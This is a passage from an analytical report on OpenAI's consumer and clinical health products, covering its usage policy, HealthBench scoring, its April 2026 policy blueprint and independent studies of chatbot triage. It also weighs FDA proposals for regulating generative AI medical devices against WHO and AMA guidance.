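These products fit the AMA's idea of augmented intelligence much better than ChatGPT Health does, because a licensed person reads the output and is responsible for what happens next. Much of the reported benefit so far is saved time. At the hospital group AdventHealth, staff who phone patients after discharge used to spend 10 to 20 minutes documenting each call. OpenAI says a pilot cut this to about five minutes and raised the number of calls staff made from around eight a day to between 12 and 14. Boston Children's Hospital reported saving about 60,000 hours of work and said AI had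 helped diagnose more than 40 previously unresolved rare conditions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s growing healthcare footprint*.

### What the usage policy forbids

In October 2025 OpenAI revised its usage policy to bar tailored advice that requires a licence, "such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. ChatGPT continued to answer medical questions, as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* explained, though many users had thought it would stop. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* treats the clause as a way to shift liability from the company to its users.

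The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, is clearer. It forbids "building or offering AI tools" that give other people such advice without a licensed professional. People may ask ChatGPT about their own rash, but a start-up may not use an OpenAI model to sell personal skin diagnoses with no doctor involved. Customers may not suggest that the AI holds professional credentials, and they may not automate high-stakes medical actions without human review.

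These rules apply to OpenAI's customers, but ChatGPT itself will interpret a person's blood results with no licensed professional in the conversation. OpenAI would presumably call this information rather than advice that needs a licence. The WHO relies on a similar distinction in its internal rules. That distinction is even harder to maintain once the chatbot has read someone's medical records.

### How HealthBench works

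OpenAI measures the quality of its models' health answers mainly with HealthBench, a test it released in May 2025. HLTH (2025) reports that the test contains 5,000 simulated conversations between an AI model and either a member of the public or a clinician. Each ends with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the reply. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who wrote a separate marking scheme for every conversation. The schemes contain 48,562 criteria in total, roughly ten per conversation.

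*OpenAI releases HealthBench open source* (2025) explains that the criteria can be positive or negative, and that each carries a number of points. Another AI model checks which ones the reply meets. The score is then:

score = points earned ÷ maximum positive points

Suppose a user writes that one calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight, and asks how to relieve it. An invented marking scheme might look like this:

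| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says it could be a blood clot and urges care the same day | +10 | Yes |
| Asks about chest pain or breathlessness | +6 | No |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Yes |
| Recommends massaging the calf, which could dislodge a clot | −8 | Yes |

The reply earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 points. The maximum counts only the positive criteria, 10 + 6 + 4 = 20, so the score is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. Without the advice about massage, the same reply would score 70%. A friendly, readable reply that recommended only massage would score −20%.

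The score therefore measures how closely a reply matches what physicians wanted to see, and OpenAI warns against reading such scores as "percentage accuracy". A reply with no errors can lose points for leaving out a useful question. An average over thousands of conversations can also hide a few dangerous replies, which matter most to the WHO and the AMA. The test covers only one reply, so it cannot show whether a real person would have mentioned the flight, understood the answer or gone to hospital.

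HealthBench is still clearly better than the exam questions that the WHO dismissed as evidence of safe care. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Nigam Shah of Stanford, who works on another set of medical AI tests, called physician-written criteria "a very good way" to evaluate answers. He also welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish the data, which lets outsiders run the test on any company's model. In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, a harder version built around clinicians' work. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored higher on it than physicians' written answers (Optometry Times, 2026).

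OpenAI also monitors real conversations, and in June 2026 it announced that the share of health responses with at least one possible factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not give the starting rate, so the share could have fallen from 10% to about 3%, or from 0.1% to about 0.03%. With billions of health messages a week, even 0.03% could mean hundreds of thousands of such responses.

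### The April 2026 blueprint

The first proposal in *Keeping Patients First* is that patients should be able to take their health data wherever they like. A federal rule already stops many providers from blocking patients' access to their electronic records. OpenAI wants the rule to cover every provider, including laboratories and pharmacies outside government programmes, and wants similar rights over appointment details and data from wearable devices. It also says that companies not covered by HIPAA "should" encrypt health data, give users control and be open about training, but it does not ask for a law requiring this.

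OpenAI would prohibit AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed clinicians. This is close to the AMA's request, and people would at least know when they were talking to a machine. But OpenAI opposes rules that would make clinicians tell patients every time they use AI. It argues that patients would soon ignore the notices, and that doctors already have a duty to explain their decisions. That argument is persuasive for software that tidies up a doctor's notes, but less so when a model suggested the diagnosis, because a patient might reasonably want to ask whether the doctor checked it.

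The blueprint also calls for regulatory sandboxes, in which a state relaxes some of its rules so that a hospital or company can test a product under supervision for a limited time. Regulators could stop a test that posed an unacceptable risk, and the FDA would keep its authority over medical devices. Utah's prescription pilot, which alarmed AMA delegates in June, is a similar experiment. OpenAI would have the AI pass a case to a professional "when risk requires it", whereas under the AMA's policy the treating physician directs the tool from the start.

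OpenAI's last proposals concern the FDA, which has tended to review devices one disease or medical specialty at a time. This suits software that looks for strokes on a brain scan, but not a model that can discuss anything from acne to chemotherapy. OpenAI suggests that for higher-risk systems, companies should prove safety with representative cases and continued monitoring, without a separate submission for every condition. It also wants the FDA to say more clearly which AI tools it does not regulate. The AMA wants a clearer boundary too, but mainly so that chatbots that diagnose mental illness face review. OpenAI's examples of low-risk tools are ones that clinicians use, and it does not say how ChatGPT Health should be classified.

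Experts said in STAT's *OpenAI wants to 'have their cake and eat it too'* that OpenAI's proposals were somewhat reasonable but disproportionately benefited the company. David Blumenthal, a Harvard professor and former national coordinator for health IT, said that OpenAI was trying to sound responsible while "wanting the markets to stay open for their products". Former regulators said in *OpenAI's health policy wishlist* (Aguilar, 2026) that every proposal would be very good for OpenAI.

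Easier access to medical records would help OpenAI, but it would also help patients, whichever app they used, and the federal government was already moving in that direction. The proposed ban on posing as a clinician would change almost nothing for OpenAI, because its own usage policy has a similar rule and California already has such a law, as the law firm Hooper Lundy noted. OpenAI takes more of a risk in proposing AI pilots in Medicare, Medicaid and public hospitals, with published results on waiting times, costs and health, since the results might be poor. It does not propose independent audits of ChatGPT or compulsory reports when a consumer comes to harm, both of which would burden the company far more.

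### Requests and responses compared

The AMA's requests in this table on privacy, disclosure and FDA review come from its letters about mental health chatbots, so they are narrower than the WHO's.

| Subject | What the WHO or the AMA asks for | What OpenAI does or proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | WHO: independent audits after release, with results for different groups of users | Tests its own models with physicians' help, and publishes HealthBench for others to use |
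| Privacy | AMA: clear consent, and limits on how long companies keep sensitive conversations | Asks before using connected records and does not train on them, but keeps chats until the user deletes them |
| Evidence of benefit | WHO: clear evidence before widespread routine use | Released ChatGPT Health to a small group, then to all US adults; proposes public pilots for AI in health care |
| Expert involvement | WHO: clinicians and patients involved from early in the design | Has more than 260 physicians review answers, and collects feedback from early users |
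| Disclosure | AMA: a chatbot should say that it is a machine and whether a clinician is overseeing it | Supports a ban on posing as a clinician, but opposes blanket disclosure rules for clinicians |
| Outside regulation | WHO: a government agency to assess health AI; AMA: FDA review of chatbots that diagnose or treat | Supports FDA review of higher-risk tools by a simpler route, clearer exemptions for others, and sandboxes |

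OpenAI follows the guidance most closely on disclosure and least closely on evidence of benefit. It had six months between the limited and general releases to collect such evidence, but the findings it announced in July were about where people held their conversations and how well the models answered. For benefits to patients, it cites studies of other tools. One found fewer errors at Penda Health when clinicians used an AI assistant. In another, of more than 155,000 adults, people who used a chatbot about HIV prevention were three times as likely to start preventive medication as those who did not. However, people who choose to use such a chatbot may already be more interested in treatment, and this one gave standard information and reminders, so the study provides little evidence about the benefits of asking ChatGPT open-ended questions.

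OpenAI's physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 sample answers by June 2026. They can improve the answers, but OpenAI chose them, and they do not speak for their profession. The company also cites AMA surveys to show that doctors are adopting AI. It prefers the figure of 81%, which covers any professional use, to the AMA's 72% for clinical practice. The AMA's surveys are not an endorsement of ChatGPT, and neither is the WHO's use of an OpenAI model to run S.A.R.A.H. Searches found no formal engagement between OpenAI and the WHO or the AMA, though OpenAI does have a formal health partnership with the Gates Foundation, Horizon1000, which works with African leaders (GeekWire, 2026).

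OpenAI and the AMA both want clinicians to stay responsible, but the AMA would make developers liable when a tool fails. OpenAI's blueprint leaves final responsibility with the clinician and doesn't mention liability. Neither approach works for someone at home asking a chatbot about a swollen calf, because no clinician is there to take responsibility. OpenAI's terms place most of the responsibility on the user, and the Florida lawsuit may test whether a court agrees.

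## Where the positions part, and what the evidence shows

OpenAI can show that its models write good answers, but the WHO and the AMA worry about the people who read them. HealthBench scores a single reply, so it provides little evidence about those readers. Researchers outside the company have begun to study them, and the results are worse than the models' exam scores would suggest.

### Does skill on tests reach the patient?

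*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment so far, a University of Oxford randomised trial with 1,298 people chosen to represent UK adults. Doctors wrote the medical scenarios, which included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to an emergency department. The researchers assigned each person to consult one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use their usual resources, such as a search engine.

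The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, with no participant in between. The publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), has the results:

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose a correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than people without one.

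The models alone were nearly perfect at diagnosis, so most of the diagnostic errors came from the conversation. When choosing what to do, the models alone were already wrong more than four times in ten, so even a perfectly clear conversation would still often have led to wrong advice. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News, in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. That explanation fits the diagnosis results in the table's first column much better than the results in the second, on what to do, which matter most to someone deciding whether to call an ambulance.

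Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often left out details or got them wrong, and the models sometimes produced misleading information. Small changes in wording led to very different answers. When a reply mixed good and bad suggestions, participants had trouble telling them apart.

None of the participants was ill, which could bias the result either way. Someone with a real headache knows details that a written scenario omits and has more reason to keep asking questions. But the participants left things out even with a doctor's written account of the case in front of them, so a frightened person at home might do worse.

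The age of the models is a bigger problem, since all three came out in 2024. OpenAI's physician panel found that replies from GPT-5.5 Instant requested missing information more often than doctors' replies did, and such requests would have helped most in the Oxford study. But the panel judged only written replies, so its findings don't show whether a layperson would supply that information properly or act on the advice that followed.

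Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai independently tested ChatGPT Health on triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where to seek it. They published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* in February 2026, within seven weeks of the product's launch. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers ran each case under 16 sets of conditions, for 960 responses. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, three physicians independently sorted the cases into four levels of urgency.

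ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels of urgency, but it recommended too much care in 65% of non-urgent situations and too little in 52% of emergencies. Some summaries give 35% and 48% as the error rates, but these are almost certainly the shares it got right. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that ChatGPT Health told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It did recognise textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions.

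Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that in a case of early respiratory failure, ChatGPT Health described the danger in its explanation but then advised the patient to wait. Similarly, the Oxford models named the condition far more often than they chose the right action. Identifying a condition and judging how urgently to act seem to be separate skills, and medical exams mostly test the first.

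The system's advice also shifted towards less urgent care when the case included someone playing down the symptoms, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). If the chance of such a shift were 10% without the remark, an odds ratio of 11.7 would raise it to about 57%. Patients and their relatives often play down symptoms. Messages directing people to crisis support appeared inconsistently in cases of suicidal thinking, one of the problems the AMA wants Congress to address. The results were better on bias, which is a WHO concern, with no significant effect of race or gender.

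The 52% figure comes from a stress test, so it does not mean that ChatGPT misses half of all real emergencies. The 960 responses came from just 60 cases, and only some of those were emergencies, so a handful of difficult ones could move the figure a lot. OpenAI has also changed its models since. Even so, clinicians wrote the cases and probably described the symptoms better than most patients would. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, quoted in TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, said that in 2026 LLMs were "least safe at the clinical extremes".

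Repeating the Oxford trial with current models would settle much of this disagreement, especially if the participants had real symptoms. A telephone advice line would be a good place to run it. Callers who agreed could consult the chatbot first and then speak to a nurse, who would assess them without seeing what the chatbot had said. Until someone runs such a trial, OpenAI has reasonable grounds for thinking that its newer models are safer, but it hasn't shown that people who use them for health advice are safer as a result.

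### A doctor, or no care at all?

The AMA tends to compare a chatbot with a doctor, while OpenAI compares it with having no clinic open. The choice matters a lot because the effect of bad advice depends on what the patient would have done without it. Telling the patient with ketoacidosis that a check within two days will do could kill her if she would otherwise have gone to hospital that evening. If she had planned to wait a week, it might get her seen sooner.

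OpenAI's best evidence from real care comes from Kenya. In 2025 the company and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, reported a study of AI Consult, an assistant that checked clinicians' notes during visits and flagged possible mistakes. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in the share of patients who later said they felt no better.

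AI Consult probably succeeded largely because clinicians used it instead of patients. It ran on GPT-4o, one of the models that failed to help the public in the Oxford trial. In Nairobi, a clinician had already questioned and examined the patient and recorded the findings, so the model had decent information to work from. The clinician could also ignore a bad suggestion. People using a chatbot at home have neither advantage. The study is therefore good evidence for what the AMA calls augmented intelligence but rather weak evidence for ChatGPT Health, although OpenAI cites it in support of its health work generally. It does support OpenAI's claim that AI can improve care in places with few doctors, at least when a trained person is present.

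The HIV-prevention study that OpenAI cites is closer to how the public uses chatbots, because people used the chatbot themselves. But they also chose whether to use it, and that self-selection can produce a gap like the study's threefold difference in starting preventive medication even when a tool has no effect.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 20% of people already interested in the medication will start it, compared with 2% of everyone else, whether or not they use the chatbot. If half of the chatbot's users are already interested, but only 10% of non-users are, then 11% of users will start the medication (half of 20% plus half of 2%), compared with 3.8% of non-users. Users are almost three times as likely to start, even though the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

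Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as age or earlier HIV tests, but medical records seldom show how motivated someone was at a given time. The chatbot may well have helped, since starting this kind of medication involves some awkward questions that people might prefer to ask a machine. But the study can't show how much of the threefold difference came from the chatbot.

For someone without a doctor, the fairest comparison is with what they would have done otherwise. The control group in the Oxford trial comes closest, because those participants could search the web or rely on their own judgement. The 2024 models didn't have to beat a physician on this comparison, but participants who used them still did no better than the control group, which weakens OpenAI's argument about access.

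A proper test would recruit people who have no regular doctor and offer a random half of them a chatbot and some help in using it. Researchers would count delays in emergency care and wasted trips in both groups. To avoid self-selection, they would have to compare everyone offered the chatbot, including those who ignored it, with everyone who was not. ChatGPT is free, so some of the control group would use it anyway, making any effect harder to detect. OpenAI was in a better position than anyone to avoid that. When it opened ChatGPT Health to a limited group in January 2026, it could have picked the early users at random and compared them with people still waiting.

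### Is "not intended for diagnosis" a real limit?

US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, so a thermometer sold for detecting fevers is a medical device, while a very similar one sold for making sweets is not. The FDA can consider a product's advertising and design as well as its label, so a disclaimer only partly protects a company. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but also invites users to connect their medical records and ask about test results.

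In January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents on software it does not actively regulate. The guidance on clinical decision support gave developers more freedom to offer a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It rests on an exemption that Congress created in 2016 for software used by health professionals who can check its reasoning, so it doesn't cover advice to patients. The guidance on general wellness covers low-risk products that encourage healthy habits, which clearly includes a chatbot that suggests an earlier bedtime. A chatbot that interprets a worrying blood test fits neither document, though that alone does not make it a medical device.

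The FDA directly addressed generative AI in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. It proposed judging risk on two scales. The first runs from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting without supervision. The second measures how much harm could follow if the user relied on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists some of the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only provides text.

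Several details of the FDA's thinking would affect consumer chatbots. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency may treat tools for patients as riskier than tools for professionals, because patients often cannot recognise a wrong answer. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that the FDA also thinks advice can direct someone without using words like "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. The AMA made much the same point about disclaimers in April. The FDA would also count needless trips to hospital as a harm, so a company couldn't satisfy the agency by having its chatbot send everyone to hospital.

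Suppose a user uploads blood results that show potassium at 6.8 millimoles per litre, when the usual upper limit is about 5, and asks whether to go to hospital. A level that high can stop the heart, but a damaged blood sample can produce the same reading. ChatGPT might explain what potassium does and give the normal range, which is information but doesn't help the user decide. Adding that people with this result usually need care the same day would direct the user to seek it. If ChatGPT instead suggested that the sample was probably damaged and that a doctor could repeat the test next week, it would be directing the user to stay at home, and mentioning a doctor would not make that advice safer.

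OpenAI's disclaimer reads the same in all three cases, so it is hard to see how it limits what the product does. Refusing the question would be a strict limit, but it would be worse for this user. The safest reply is also the most directive one, because the user needs to hear that the result may be an emergency. Regulators should keep this in mind, because if a company could escape review by keeping its chatbot's answers vague, it would have a good reason to make the chatbot less useful just when someone needs a clear answer.

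The FDA's ideas on testing would help here. It suggests evaluating the finished product as people would use it, rather than the underlying model. Developers would first use benchmarks to check, among other things, whether the product recognises emergencies and asks follow-up questions. They would then confirm the results in realistic conditions, which might involve real patients' messages, trained actors or, for some products, a prospective study. The Oxford results are a reason to be wary of using actors, because much of the trouble there came from people who didn't know what to mention, whereas a trained actor may know this.

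The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a product, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. That is fair, but monitoring finds some failures only after they have hurt someone, and the WHO asked in 2023 for the evidence to come first. The FDA is already trying a version of this approach. MedTech Dive describes a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data without first getting the usual authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

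None of this is binding yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not even draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA followed its 2019 discussion paper on AI with an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years after that. The law firm also sees a more basic gap, because the two scales apply only to products that are already medical devices and the FDA did not say which generative AI functions count as devices.

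The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, published its report *GenAI*. The AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, which is compatible with the FDA's two scales. Other groups argued about who should be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health-care providers want technology companies to be responsible, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. That argument is even stronger when a patient uses a chatbot without a clinician.

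Business groups liked the two scales as well. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group whose members include AI developers, asked the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) not to count products outside the legal definition of a device as devices. Under that limit, if the FDA accepts OpenAI's account of what ChatGPT is for, the agency's careful thinking about patients and chest pain may never apply to the chatbot that most patients use.

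Regulation should depend on what a product regularly does rather than what its maker says it is for. Once a chatbot tells people whether their own symptoms or test results can wait, and a wrong answer could kill them, the FDA should be able to test it. Pulling ChatGPT off the market until it passed would be impractical, and a slow review of every update would keep people on older, probably worse models. Running the same independent triage test on each major version, with compulsory reports of serious harm, would avoid most of these problems. The FDA or Congress could settle whether giving this kind of advice legally makes a general chatbot a medical device. In the meantime, OpenAI could publish how often ChatGPT tells people to seek urgent care and how often it tells them to wait.
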